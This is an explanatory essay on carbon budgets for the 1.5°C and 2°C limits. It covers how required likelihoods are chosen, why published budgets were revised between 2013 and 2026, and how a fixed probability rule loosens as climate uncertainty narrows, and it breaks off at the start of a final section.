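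The IPCC scale defines when an outcome can accurately be called "likely." Whether a likely success is good enough depends on how bad failure would be. A two-in-three chance of being right could be more than enough for a picnic forecast, but the same chance of a safe flight could be reckless to accept. The scale does not cover the severity of failure.

### The likelihoods the IPCC listed

The IPCC gave governments several likelihoods to choose from. In 2013 and 2014 it published carbon budgets for chances of more than 33, 50 and 66 percent. Its 2018 special report on 1.5°C used 33, 50 and 67 percent, and in 2021 it added 17 and 83 percent.

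The change from 66 to 67 percent makes no practical difference, because both stand for two-thirds. The 83 percent level comes from the same convention and marks the upper end of an IPCC "likely range". Lamboll and Rogelj describe it as roughly one standard deviation from the median.

The method of calculation has strongly affected how much a higher likelihood shrinks the budget. Rogelj, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Differences between carbon budget estimates unravelled*, compared the IPCC's 2013–2014 budgets for 2°C, counted from the late nineteenth century. When IPCC authors considered only the warming from CO2, the budget was 4,440 GtCO2 for more than a 50 percent chance and 3,670 for more than 66 percent, a difference of 770. When they included other gases, the two budgets were about 3,010 and 2,900 GtCO2, a difference of only 110.

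The CO2-only budgets relied on an expert judgement of the full range of TCRE. The others relied on a count of how many of the available climate models stayed below 2°C, which Rogelj and his co-authors considered a narrower scientific basis. Both kinds of budget carried the same percentages, but a 66 percent share of models is not the same as a 66 percent probability, because nobody designed the set of models to represent every way the climate might behave.

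### Why 1.5°C usually goes with 50 percent

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised "holding the increase in the global average temperature to well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C, but again they named no probability. Rogelj, Schleussner and Hare, in *Getting It Right Matters*, pointed out that the agreement defines neither phrase precisely and that decision-makers must deal with scientific uncertainty by choosing a likelihood. As examples, they gave 66 percent for a warming limit in general and 50 percent for 1.5°C.

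The odds differ partly because a promise to "hold" warming below a limit suggests a higher chance of success than a promise to "pursue" one. Lamboll and Rogelj describe "well below 2°C" as a legal ceiling, and 1.5°C as a level that governments must keep pursuing even if the world exceeds it for a time.

A more practical reason was a shortage of scenarios. In the 2010 gap report, one chart for 1.5°C was empty because the economic models had produced no emissions path in that category of likelihood. Four years later the IPCC published a 50 percent budget for 1.5°C. CICERO's *What does "well below 2°C" mean?*, a commentary from a Norwegian climate research centre, showed that this budget was based on just two almost identical scenarios from a single model. The IPCC's total budget for 1.5°C, 2,300 to 2,350 GtCO2, had a narrow range because there were so few scenarios, but a reader could easily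 have mistaken that narrowness for precision.

The remaining CO2 budget was also shrinking. By 2026 the budget for a 67 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C was down to about two years of emissions. Anyone who insisted on that chance would have had to describe a path that hardly any model could produce.

Keeping to the budget for a 50 percent chance of 1.5°C would give a better than 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C, as far as the stated uncertainties go. In the 2026 table, the budget for a 90 percent chance of 2°C is 600 GtCO2, more than four times the 50 percent budget for 1.5°C. It therefore makes some sense to pair 50 percent with 1.5°C, as the aim, and 67 percent with 2°C, as the limit that people want to be surer of keeping. But this justification came after the fact, since governments in Durban applied the phrase "likely chance" to 1.5°C as well.

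The wording also leaves open how often a single year may exceed the limit. If the long-term average settled at exactly 1.5°C, natural variability would push about half of all years above it. Rogelj, Schleussner and Hare calculated that allowing only one year in twenty above 1.5°C would cut the budget by about 420 GtCO2. They argued from the definitions in the 1992 climate convention that governments meant the long-term average, and the IPCC's budgets use that interpretation.

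### The UK committee's two-part rule

Britain's Committee on Climate Change, an independent body that advises the government on its emissions targets, had taken a different approach in its first report, *Building a low-carbon economy* (2008). It needed a global emissions path from which to derive a British target. It judged the possible paths by the highest temperature of the century and imposed two conditions.

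Slides by the climate scientist Brian Hoskins, who sat on the committee, include both conditions. The first is that the "50:50 level should be close to 2ºC", and the second is that the probability of reaching 3–4°C "should be very low". Meinshausen and Hare described the second more precisely, as a less than 1 percent chance of exceeding 4°C.

A likelihood for 2°C alone would not have limited how far temperatures could rise if that target were missed. The committee accepted even odds of exceeding 2°C, which it would have preferred to avoid, but allowed only a 1 percent chance of the much greater warming it feared most. Of the likelihoods in use around 2010, this 1 percent most resembles risk limits in other fields, where regulators allow smaller probabilities for worse harms.

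Critics focused on the other half of the rule. Clark (2008) objected in *Climate change committee should take its own advice* that the committee claimed to aim for 2°C while recommending a path with a nearly 70 percent chance of exceeding it. Under that path, global emissions would peak within ten years and then fall by 3 percent a year. He asked why the committee had not included a more ambitious scenario.

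Part of the discrepancy comes from the phrase "close to". A path with an even chance of staying below 2.2°C, for example, satisfies it but will probably exceed 2°C. The estimate of climate sensitivity also matters. PIK researchers calculated that the committee's emissions, about 2,000 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent from 2000 to 2050, implied roughly a 50 percent chance of exceeding 2°C, but published estimates of climate sensitivity gave anything from 29 to 70 percent for the same emissions. Clark's figure was at the top of that range, but he was right that the rule did not require warming to stay below 2°C.

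### The case for better odds

Kevin Anderson and Alice Bows, two British climate researchers, turned this kind of complaint into a general argument in *Beyond 'dangerous' climate change* (2011). They compared what governments said about 2°C with the emissions paths that governments and their advisers used. A promise to "hold" warming below a limit, or a statement that it "must not" exceed one, suggests to an ordinary listener that failure is improbable. Yet the official paths often had at least about an even chance of exceeding 2°C. Anderson and Bows concluded that governments should either cut emissions far faster or stop claiming that their plans would meet the commitment.

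Their argument rests on the ordinary meaning of governments' own words, not on any view about how dangerous 2°C is. "Hold below" plainly excludes a 60 percent chance of failure and perhaps a 33 percent chance, but it doesn't specify a number, so someone still has to decide whether 10 percent would be low enough.

Governments agreed in Cancún to stay "below" 2°C, which most analysts took to mean a 66 percent chance of doing so. In Paris five years later, the same governments changed the wording to "well below". Lamboll and Rogelj argue that the stronger wording must require a probability clearly above 66 percent, because otherwise the added word would have changed nothing.

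In *An emission pathway classification reflecting the Paris Agreement climate objectives* (2022), Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues interpret "well below 2°C" as a 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C, the threshold for "very likely" on the IPCC scale. Studies from 2011 and 2017 had already used that level. Lamboll and Rogelj consider 83 percent a reasonable choice with precedent.

CICERO's commentary had set a much looser standard, counting scenarios with at least a 66 percent chance of staying below 2°C as "well below 2°C" because their central estimate of warming was about 1.6°C. On this view, policymakers could use the IPCC's existing scenarios to see what the Paris goal required, without waiting for new ones. That position is open to Lamboll and Rogelj's objection that if 66 percent satisfied both agreements, the negotiators who fought for stronger language gained nothing.

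The treaty's wording is a better argument for some number above 66 percent than for any particular one. "Very likely" (at least 90 percent) is the next step up on the IPCC scale, and 83 percent comes from measuring one standard deviation from the middle. Like 66 percent, both levels were existing conventions. Advocates of 90 percent can fairly say that their reading fits the treaty better, but they have not shown that a 10 percent chance of exceeding 2°C is the right amount of risk to take.

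In *Well below 2 °C* (2017), Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan based their argument on harm instead. They classed warming above 1.5°C as dangerous, above 3°C as catastrophic, and above 5°C as "unknown", a category that included threats to human existence. They then considered both the central estimate of warming and the warming that has only a 5 percent chance of occurring. They estimated that, with unchecked emissions, the 5 percent case would become catastrophic by 2050.

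Xu and Ramanathan looked for policies that would keep the central estimate of warming below the dangerous level and the 5 percent case below the catastrophic one. The UK committee's rule has the same structure, but Xu and Ramanathan set both temperatures lower and allowed a higher probability of the extreme case. They illustrated the stakes with everyday choices, such as the fact that few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing.

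That comparison recurs in this debate. Meinshausen and Hare said nobody would get into a car with a one-in-four chance of not arriving, and WBGU mentioned traffic and disease. It is a good argument against complacency about the odds, but it is less helpful for choosing a level, because a traveller can easily stay at home, while the world in 2009 could not avoid all risk of 2°C whatever it did. Exceeding 2°C slightly is also quite unlike a plane crash. The comparison is much stronger for 4°C or 5°C, for which the UK committee and Xu and Ramanathan demanded the lowest probabilities.

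### Feasibility and the limits of the evidence

The most common defence of modest likelihoods has been that higher ones are out of reach. In a policy brief, CCCEP, a British research centre for climate economics and policy, concluded that the world might be unable to ensure more than a 50-50 chance of limiting warming to 2°C. It warned that even this would be demanding, but said that well-designed policies could achieve it.

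The UNEP assessors explained that such judgements depend on how fast emissions can fall. Power stations last around 40 years and buildings much longer. If people built no new infrastructure that emits CO2 and let the old wear out, emissions from energy and industry would fall by about 3 percent a year. The fastest sustained cuts in the economic models they reviewed were about 3.5 percent a year. Some studies suggested that up to 6 percent was possible for a limited time under the right conditions. Each year of delay raised the rate of cuts needed to achieve any given likelihood.

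den Elzen and colleagues cautioned that these were not hard laws. The models represent the technology and costs that experts could foresee in 2010, and the set of feasible paths could grow or shrink. They also warned that a later or higher peak in emissions would use up the margin of error that people would need if the climate turned out to be worse than expected.

Feasibility can explain why a government accepts a risk, but it can't show that the risk is small or tolerable. WBGU made this distinction when it said that choosing 67 percent meant taking a greater risk to gain political flexibility. Later users of the figure usually left that out, so readers can mistake a political concession for a safety standard.

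The feasibility of a 90 percent requirement also depends on the warming limit. For 1.5°C, it would leave 10 GtCO2 in 2026, about three months of emissions. For 2°C, it would leave 600 GtCO2, or 14 years of emissions at the 2025 rate, compared with 20 years at 67 percent. The stated likelihoods leave out several uncertainties, so a true 90 percent chance would require a smaller budget. Still, the table gives no reason to dismiss a 90 percent requirement as impossible for 2°C.

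A more technical reply is that scientists know the middle of the range much better than its edges. Meinshausen and colleagues estimated that climate sensitivity had a 68 percent chance of lying between 2.3°C and 4.5°C. When they widened the interval to 90 percent, the lower end hardly moved, to 2.1°C, while the upper end jumped to 7.1°C. High likelihoods depend on exactly this upper end. (For low-emission paths, peak warming depends more closely on the climate's response over decades than on its eventual response, so the effect on a budget is smaller than these figures suggest.)

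The same problem appears in their budgets. They labelled one budget as having a 20 percent chance of exceeding 2°C, but the published estimates of that chance ranged from 8 to 37 percent. The 90 percent budgets of Lamboll and colleagues, which depended heavily on the zero emissions commitment, have a similar weakness.

If scientists cannot reliably distinguish an 80 percent budget from a 90 percent one, publishing the 90 percent budget may suggest knowledge they lack. This objection applies even more strongly to the UK committee's 1 percent, which concerns the far edge of the range. But poor knowledge of the extremes does not make them less likely, and the published estimates of climate sensitivity extend further at the high end than at the low end. A government could keep the requirement and leave a wider margin, but it would then have to treat the 90 percent as a rough instruction to be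 careful rather than a measured frequency.

Another reason IPCC authors do not recommend a stricter level is that their mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and choosing a required likelihood means deciding how much risk to impose on other people. Rogelj gave essentially this answer in 2021 to the critic who accused him of legitimising further emissions.

The IPCC left the choice to others, but it had to decide which likelihoods to print. In 2013 and 2014 the strictest was "more than 66 percent", so a government could find a budget for a 33 percent chance of staying below 2°C but not for a 90 percent chance. In 2021 the IPCC added 83 percent, which gave governments a more cautious option. It also added 17 percent, which no government has proposed as an aim, and this kept the table symmetrical around 50.

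### Can policymakers pick the budget they like?

A table with several likelihoods also gives governments some room to relax a target without appearing to do so. In a 2017 blog post, *0.5°C makes a big difference for mitigation*, Glen Peters, a climate researcher at CICERO, calculated that lowering the required likelihood for 2°C from 66 to 50 percent would allow another 800 GtCO2, if warming from other gases stayed the same. Openly raising the limit to 2.5°C, while keeping the likelihood at 66 percent, would allow only slightly more, an extra 900 GtCO2.

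The difference between the 67 and 50 percent budgets is smaller in recent estimates, because much of the warming has now happened and less remains to be predicted. Forster and colleagues put it at 190 GtCO2 for 2°C, which is still four and a half years of emissions.

Peters wrote that the IPCC "for some reason" often reported a 66 percent chance of staying below 2°C, while the IEA generally used 50 percent in its yearly outlook. Readers who compared the two organisations' 2°C scenarios could attribute the differences to disagreement about energy or the climate, when they came partly from the choice of likelihood.

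Differences in method gave policymakers an even wider choice of budgets. In *Beyond carbon budgets* (2018), Peters observed that one published budget for 1.5°C allowed about 20 more years of current emissions, while another was already used up, and that both were defensible. He wanted researchers to move on from the idea of a single correct budget.

The review by Rogelj, Schaeffer and colleagues contains a good example. All four of the estimates below are for a 66 percent chance, or slightly better, of staying below 2°C, counted from 2015:

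| Type of budget | GtCO2 from 2015 | Years at 40 GtCO2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Warming from CO2 only | 1,620 | 40 |
| All gases, measured when a high-emission scenario passes 2°C | 850 | 21 |
| All gases, scenarios that stay below 2°C, up to peak warming | 590–1,240 | 15–31 |
| All gases, scenarios that stay below 2°C, up to 2100 | 470–1,020 | 12–26 |

A minister who wanted to delay could have cited the first line, and an activist could have cited the low end of the range in the last line. Both would have been quoting scientific estimates for the same warming limit and the same stated odds.

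In *The Paris Agreement and the inherent inconsistency of climate policymaking* (2016), the German political scientist Oliver Geden explained why politicians might welcome such leeway. He argued that scientists expect governments' words, decisions and actions to match, but politicians often handle the three separately and find the inconsistency useful. They can satisfy one audience with an ambitious warming limit and another with a generous budget. If Geden is right, more precise budgets will not by themselves produce stricter policy, because politicians benefit from the imprecision.

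Lamboll and Rogelj cite Geden when they discuss whether the Paris wording was deliberately ambiguous. They calculate that a 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C is nearly as strict as a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C. Negotiators may have written two targets that could mean almost the same thing so that each side could claim the one it wanted, or they may not have realised how close the two were.

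Defenders of carbon budgets reply that the estimates differ for reasons that anyone can check. Of the four types of budget, Rogelj and colleagues called the CO2-only budget the most scientifically robust but the least relevant to real policy, since people also emit other gases. For the 2°C limit they recommended the range of 590 to 1,240 GtCO2, which comes from scenarios that include all gases and stay below the limit. This excludes the most convenient estimate, but the top of the remaining range is still about twice the bottom, mainly because of different assumptions about other gases and the exact probability.

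WBGU defended the budget on political grounds. Before anyone proposed a budget, governments bargained freely over national targets, and nobody could easily tell what chance of success the combined targets implied. With a budget, governments would have to state the probability along with the start date and the population year. A government could still choose a low probability, but other governments and voters could see that choice. This defence works only if governments state the likelihood. They did not do so at Cancún or Paris, so analysts chose it for them.

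Meinshausen and Hare conceded in their 2009 note that a budget is not enough to guide policy. They wrote that people who come to believe only the long-term total matters may put off cuts until the necessary pace is no longer politically feasible. They therefore wanted governments to set emissions targets for particular years before 2050, which investors and voters could check much sooner than the final total.

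## Why did the budgets change between 2013 and 2026?

The IPCC's assessment of 2013–2014 gave a budget of 550 GtCO2 for a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The latest estimate, from 2026, is 130 GtCO2. People emitted more than enough CO2 in the meantime to account for the fall, but researchers also revised the estimate itself, first upward by about 300 GtCO2 and later downward by more than 100.

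Each budget counts from its own start date, so two published figures can differ even if nobody has learned anything new. The last column below restates every 50 percent budget from the start of 2020 by adding or subtracting the CO2 emitted between that date and the budget's original start date. Any change from one row to the next in that column is a revision of the estimate. All figures are in GtCO2.

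| Estimate for 1.5°C | Counts from the start of | 50% | 66 or 67% | 50%, restated from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013–2014 | 2011 | 550 | 400 | 190 |
| IPCC, 2018 | 2018 | 580 | 420 | 500 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2020 | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| Lamboll and colleagues, 2023 | 2023 | 250 | | 370 |
| Yearly update, 2023 | 2023 | 250 | 150 | 370 |
| Yearly update, 2024 | 2024 | 200 | 150 | 360 |
| Yearly update, 2025 | 2025 | 130 | 80 | 340 |
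| Yearly update, 2026 | 2026 | 130 | 80 | 380 |

Forster and colleagues produced the yearly updates. They rounded budgets to the nearest 50 GtCO2 in the 2023 and 2024 editions, so the small differences among the last few rows mean little. One cell is blank because Lamboll and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty about the zero emissions commitment, which makes their higher likelihoods stricter than the others in that column.

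Three comparisons account for the whole change in the 50 percent budget:

| Estimates compared | CO2 emitted between the start dates | Revision | Main reason for the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 and 2018 | −280 | +310 | New method |
| 2018 and 2021 | −80 | About 0 | New data and methods that offset each other |
| 2021 and 2026 | −250 | −120 | New data, chiefly on aerosols |

### How errors about the past shrank the early budgets

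For its 2013–2014 assessment, the IPCC took the 1.5°C budget from climate models that simulated the whole period since the nineteenth century. It added up the CO2 emissions in each simulation until warming passed 1.5°C, then subtracted the CO2 people had actually emitted. If a model simulated too much warming by the present day, that error reduced the remaining budget.

Suppose people have caused 0.90°C of warming, but a model shows 1.05°C for the same emissions. The model then has 0.45°C left before it reaches 1.5°C, while the real world has 0.60°C. At the central TCRE, the 0.15°C difference corresponds to about 330 GtCO2. The error is modest for a 150-year simulation, but it removes a quarter of the warming still allowed.

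Researchers later started from the warming that had actually occurred and used models only to estimate what further emissions would add. This stops models' historical errors from accumulating into the future. Rogelj attributes the budget's rise of about 300 GtCO2 between the 2013–2014 and 2021 reports to this change.

The new approach caused a public dispute before the IPCC adopted it. In September 2017, Richard Millar and colleagues published *Emission budgets and pathways consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C* in *Nature Geoscience*. They estimated that people had caused about 0.9°C of warming by 2015, which left 0.6°C before reaching 1.5°C. In two-thirds of the models they examined, additional warming stayed below 0.6°C if further emissions were limited to about 730 GtCO2, or about 880 GtCO2 with strong cuts in other pollutants. The IPCC's 66 percent budget, after subtracting five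 years of emissions, would have been about 200 GtCO2.

The gap was so wide because the models overestimated warming for the amount of CO2 emitted. For the total emitted by 2015, the average model showed roughly 0.3°C more warming than the team's estimate of actual human-caused warming.

Millar and a co-author, Myles Allen, wrote in the Guardian that some newspapers were wrong to report that climate models had exaggerated global warming. A discrepancy of 0.3°C makes little difference to a forecast of 3 or 4°C by 2100, but it is half of the 0.6°C of warming that their calculation left before the 1.5°C limit.

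Other climate scientists objected to the starting temperature. Stefan Rahmstorf argued on RealClimate that the 0.9°C came from a record with too few measurements in the Arctic, which is warming faster than the rest of the planet. *Interpretations of the Paris climate target* (Schurer et al., 2018) argued that the budget depends heavily on which temperature record and pre-industrial period people choose. If past warming were 1.0°C instead of 0.9°C, the budget would shrink by about 220 GtCO2.

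In its 2018 report, the IPCC accepted part of each side's case. It started from observed warming, as Millar's team had done, but used a figure of 0.97°C for 2006–2015 that included a correction for gaps in the record. At a likelihood of about 66 percent, the old IPCC budget would have had 120 GtCO2 left at the start of 2018 and Millar's about 650, while the new IPCC figure was 420. The IPCC also gave an alternative of 570 GtCO2, based on water temperatures at the sea surface instead of air temperatures above it. Much of the remaining difference from Millar's estimate therefore came from the definition of global temperature.

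At 40 GtCO2 a year, the 66 percent budget from 2013–2014 would have run out at the end of 2020. Anyone still using it would have concluded that the world had lost its two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The budget was that small largely because some simulations had warmed too much before 2015.

### Revisions that cancelled out

For the 2021 report, IPCC authors reassessed every term in the calculation, yet the 50 percent budget hardly moved once they allowed for two more years of emissions. Rogelj went through the changes one by one:

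- The estimate of warming for 2006–2015 fell from 0.97°C to 0.94°C, which added about 65 GtCO2 to the 50 percent budget and 50 to the 67 percent budget.
- The range of TCRE narrowed around the same central value. This left the 50 percent budget alone and added about 50 GtCO2 at 67 percent.
- The best estimate of the zero emissions commitment stayed at zero.
- Updates to dozens of gases, to climate sensitivity and to the carbon cycle produced no net change in future non-CO2 warming. Rogelj called this "pure luck".
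- Feedbacks such as thawing permafrost entered the main figures for the first time, at a cost of about 10 GtCO2. The 2018 authors had offered only a rough deduction of 100 GtCO2, which they kept separate.

Overall, the 50 percent budget did not change and the 67 percent budget rose by about 60 GtCO2. The separate effects add up to a few tens of GtCO2 more than these net changes, so the breakdown is approximate. Someone who saw only the two 50 percent budgets might have concluded that the science had settled, when several terms had changed and happened to cancel out.

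### Why the budget has fallen since 2021

The 50 percent budget for 1.5°C fell by 370 GtCO2 between the 2021 report and the 2026 update. Forster and colleagues traced the fall to four causes:

- People emitted about 250 GtCO2 from 2020 to 2025.
- Revised models of aerosols and other non-CO2 influences took away around 100.
- A newer set of emissions scenarios took away about 10.
- Unexpectedly warm recent years raised the estimate of past warming, which took away a few tens.

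Because of rounding, these figures add up to slightly more than 370. About two-thirds of the fall came from emissions, which anyone could have predicted in 2021 by assuming that emissions would continue as before, and the remaining third came from new information.

Most of the new information concerned past air pollution. In the revised models, aerosols cool the planet more, so cleaner air will bring more warming. According to Lamboll and colleagues, the change began with new figures for historical aerosol emissions, which modellers use to calibrate a simple climate model called MAGICC. Moving from MAGICC version 7.5.1 to 7.5.3 raised projected future warming by roughly 0.05°C and cut the budget by more than 100 GtCO2.

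The revision reached the IPCC months after the 2021 budgets came out. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions used the newer version of MAGICC and noted that it lowered the 1.5°C budget by about a fifth. The report did not include a new table, so the IPCC's official number remained the 500 GtCO2 from 2021, even though the 2022 report implied about 400.

Lamboll and colleagues published the most detailed account of any revision. They began with the IPCC's unrounded budget of 494 GtCO2 and changed one element at a time:

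| Change | Kind | Effect on the 50% budget (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions since the start of 2020 | Emissions | −117 |
| Newer version of MAGICC | Data | −112 |
| Newer set of scenarios | Data | −10 |
| Adding a second climate model, FaIR, and averaging the two | Method | +59 |
| Fitting a curve instead of a straight line to non-CO2 warming | Method | −19 |
| Measuring non-CO2 warming at peak temperature instead of at net zero | Method | −37 |
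| Simulating permafrost in MAGICC and aligning reference years | Method | −12 |
| All changes together | | −247 |

The result was 247 GtCO2, which they rounded to 250. Emissions reduced the budget by 117 GtCO2 and new data by 122. New methods reduced it by only 9, because the second model offset nearly all the other changes in method. The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

The size of each step also depends on the order of the steps. Measuring non-CO2 warming at the temperature peak reduced the budget by 37 GtCO2 in this sequence, but by 50 GtCO2 when the team made that change alone. Such a breakdown reliably identifies the large changes, but is less reliable about their exact sizes.

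### Why the estimate stayed at 130 GtCO2 for a year

The yearly updates gave a budget of 130 GtCO2 from the start of both 2025 and 2026, although people emitted about 42 GtCO2 in between. According to Climate Change Tracker, estimated human-caused warming rose less than researchers had expected, which largely cancelled the effect of another year's emissions.

A very small difference in temperature was enough. At the recent rate of 0.27°C per decade, human-caused warming should rise by nearly 0.03°C a year. The 2025 edition put it at 1.36°C for 2024, and the 2026 edition put it at 1.37°C for 2025. The shortfall of a little under 0.02°C is worth about 40 GtCO2. (The budget calculation uses ten-year averages, so this match is only approximate.)

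Emissions in 2025 still used up part of the budget. Without them, the same reassessment would have produced a figure about 40 GtCO2 higher. The favorable revision is also little help in predicting the next update, since researchers know human-caused warming over the past decade only to within a few tenths of a degree. An adjustment of 0.02°C could just as easily lower the budget and make a single year appear to use up 80 GtCO2.

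### Why two groups published different budgets for 2026

The Global Carbon Project's budget for the start of 2026, published in November 2025, was 170 GtCO2, compared with 130 GtCO2 from Forster and colleagues. The project's figure was different because it averaged two older estimates, after subtracting the emissions since each one. Subtracting six years of emissions from the IPCC's 2021 estimate of 500 GtCO2 left 250 GtCO2, and subtracting one year from the 2025 yearly update's 130 GtCO2 left about 90 GtCO2.

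The yearly update uses the IPCC's method with newer inputs, and the Global Carbon Project gave the old and new inputs equal weight, so their different figures don't come from separate measurements of the climate. The project could defend equal weighting as a hedge, because the IPCC's figure went through a much larger review, the biggest revision since then came from recalibrating a single model, and the IPCC's and the update's estimates overlap once all their uncertainties are included. But averaging an estimate with its correction keeps half of whatever the correction removed, so 130 is the better figure for what current evidence implies.

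In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* gave a remaining budget of 150 GtCO2. Zeke Hausfather and project member Pierre Friedlingstein repeated the figure in Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) and said it was less than four years of current emissions.

The November figure of 150 GtCO2 and the June figure of 130 GtCO2 probably count from different dates. The project's previous budget counted from the January after publication. If the project used the same averaging again, it would have subtracted the 43 GtCO2 projected for 2026 from both the IPCC's budget and the latest yearly update, leaving about 207 and 87 GtCO2. Their average is 147, which rounds to 150. The November figure would then count from the start of 2027, when the budget by Forster and colleagues would be down to about 90 GtCO2. The gap between the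 two groups would be 60 GtCO2 instead of the apparent 20.

Revised emissions data explain very little of these changes. Carbon Brief reported that estimates of past fossil emissions had risen by about 0.3 GtCO2 a year, mainly because cement reabsorbs less CO2 from the air than researchers had thought. Over the six years since the start of 2020, that comes to about 2 GtCO2. Emissions are among the better-known parts of the calculation. *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, the project's full report, put the total for 2025 at 42.8 GtCO2, give or take 3.2.

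### Why small revisions now look so large

A change of 0.05°C in estimated warming is worth about 110 GtCO2 at the central TCRE, however much of the budget is left. As the budget shrinks, the same change becomes a larger share of it:

| 50% budget | GtCO2 | Effect of 0.05°C, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C, from 2026 | 1,050 | 11% |
| 1.5°C, from 2020 | 500 | 22% |
| 1.5°C, from 2023 | 250 | 44% |
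| 1.5°C, from 2026 | 130 | 85% |

At higher likelihoods the effect is greater still. For the 83 percent budget, 0.05°C is worth about 80 GtCO2, and only 30 is left.

Estimates of the total carbon budget have changed little since 2021. Counted from 1850, the IPCC's 2021 figures imply a total budget of about 2,890 GtCO2 for a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, made up of 2,390 already emitted and 500 remaining. The 2026 update implies about 2,770, which is 4 percent lower. But the world had already emitted most of the total by 2020, so the whole revision came out of the remaining budget. It cut the roughly 380 GtCO2 that the 2021 report would have left for 2023 by almost a third, and the 250 it would have left for 2026 by nearly half.

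### Can a number that keeps changing work as a limit?

Lamboll and colleagues acknowledge that when a budget is small compared with its uncertainty, subtle updates can change it substantially, and that this makes budgets difficult to use. For example, a country that claimed 1 percent of the 500 GtCO2 in 2021 could have planned its power stations and transport around emitting 5 GtCO2. If it had emitted half of that by the end of 2025, it would have expected to have 2.5 GtCO2 left. Under the new estimate, a 1 percent share is only 1.3 GtCO2, even though the country kept to its plan.

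The same revision brings forward the global deadline for net zero. If emissions fell in a straight line from 42 GtCO2 a year, the world would have to reach net zero by about 2038 to stay within a budget of 250 GtCO2 from the start of 2026. With a budget of 130 GtCO2, the deadline would be early 2032, about six years sooner.

Upward revisions can weaken both the incentive to cut emissions and trust in the budgets. The 2018 revision added nearly eight years of global emissions to the budget, so a government that had ignored the 2013–2014 budget had lost much less than it thought. Politicians who remember this may hope that the next revision will help them too. Newspaper readers who learned in 2017 that the budget had more than tripled could reasonably wonder whether any of the numbers meant much.

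Defenders of revisable budgets can answer that the temperature limit has stayed at 1.5°C, and that freezing the estimate of how much CO2 it allows would not make the estimate correct. A law fixing the 2013–2014 budget would have been based on an error in the models. If governments had fixed the 2021 budget in law, they would now be planning to emit about 120 GtCO2 more than current evidence allows for the same chance of staying within 1.5°C.

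The stronger part of this defence is that researchers can now explain why a budget changed. In 2017, scientists argued in journals, blogs and newspapers over what Millar's larger budget meant, and the IPCC took another year to publish a figure that dealt with the main objections. By 2021, researchers had agreed on a list of terms to estimate separately, and Rogelj published an account of every change three days after the report. A critic who doubts the fall since then can look at the aerosol data behind it. Anyone who suspects scientists of adjusting the budget for political reasons can check each term, and will find revisions in both directions.

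But explaining a revision afterwards does not help anyone plan for the next one, and the stated likelihoods don't help much either. Most of them cover only uncertainty in TCRE, whose central estimate has not changed since 2018. The large revisions came from the treatment of past warming and from non-CO2 influences.

A government might have chosen a 67 percent chance in 2021 to protect against bad news. The global budget for that chance was 400 GtCO2. The world has since emitted 250, which leaves 150, but the 2026 table allows only 130 for even a 50 percent chance. The plan's chance of success has therefore fallen from 67 percent to slightly less than 50 percent, even though the world did not exceed the budget and TCRE turned out no worse than expected.

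## Does a fixed likelihood keep a limit equally strict as uncertainty shrinks?

The plan that began in 2021 with a 67 percent chance of success became less likely to succeed because scientists revised their central estimates. The effect of a required likelihood can also change while the central estimates stay the same. If scientists become more certain how much warming a given amount of CO2 will cause, a rule such as "at least a 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C" permits more emissions than before, and expected warming under the rule rises towards 2°C.

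Lamboll and Rogelj make this argument about "well below 2°C" in the Paris Agreement, which analysts usually translate into a likelihood between 66 and 90 percent. They conclude that all such translations become weaker over time, even if nobody decides to weaken them.

### How the margin disappears

Suppose that the possible peak temperatures on some emissions path follow a normal distribution. The median is the level that warming is as likely to exceed as not. For a 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C, the median has to be some way below 2°C, and the size of that margin depends on how widely the possible temperatures are spread:

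permitted median = warming limit − z × standard deviation

The factor z depends only on the required likelihood. It is 1.28 for 90 percent, 0.95 for 83 percent, 0.41 for 66 percent and zero for 50 percent.

As an illustration, take a standard deviation of 0.36°C:

2 − 1.28 × 0.36 = 1.54°C

If better knowledge halves the standard deviation to 0.18°C, the same rule permits a median of 1.77°C. With no uncertainty, the rule would permit 2°C. At the central TCRE, the increase from 1.54°C to 1.77°C corresponds to about 510 GtCO2, or twelve years of emissions at the 2025 rate.

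The uncertainty shrinks even without new knowledge of physics, because warming that was once forecast is eventually measured. The likely range of TCRE extends 40 percent either side of its central value. A 40 percent error amounts to 0.24°C when future CO2 is expected to cause another 0.6°C of warming, but only 0.04°C when 0.1°C remains.

Lamboll and Rogelj illustrate this with an emissions path that starts with, say, a 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C. Governments reassess it in 2060. Whether the planet has by then warmed less or more than the median forecast, so little uncertainty remains that governments can raise emissions above the original path and still have a 90 percent chance. The temperature then ends up much closer to 2°C than anyone first intended. Governments would have many chances to do this, since the Paris Agreement has them review their collective progress every five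 years.

A model by Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026), in *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, points to the same end state. They compared a planner who must choose one emissions path for 600 possible versions of the Earth with a planner who knows from the start which version is real. When the second planner takes the cheapest path that stays within a temperature limit, warming rises to the limit and stays there, because the planner gains nothing by keeping it lower.

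How quickly this happens depends on how fast scientists learn. Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, generated artificial observations of temperature and ocean heat for 2020–2050 and used them to update a simple climate model. The range containing 90 percent of the forecasts for 2100 narrowed from 1.6°C to about 0.5°C. If a normal distribution narrowed by that much, a rule requiring a 90 percent chance of staying below a limit would permit a median forecast about 0.4°C higher.

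Those figures come from a scenario with only moderate emission cuts, and scientists might learn less in a cooler world. Gasser and colleagues point out that six IPCC reports have hardly narrowed the range of climate sensitivity, and that a world that meets the Paris goals may warm too little for scientists to determine the true value. Learning less would slow the drift but not stop it, because scientists would still replace forecasts of warming with measurements as time passes.

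Measurements have errors too, so the margin may never reach zero. Scientists know human-caused warming only to within about 0.2°C. If that is two standard deviations, a 90 percent rule would still keep the median estimate about 0.13°C below the limit.

### The drift so far

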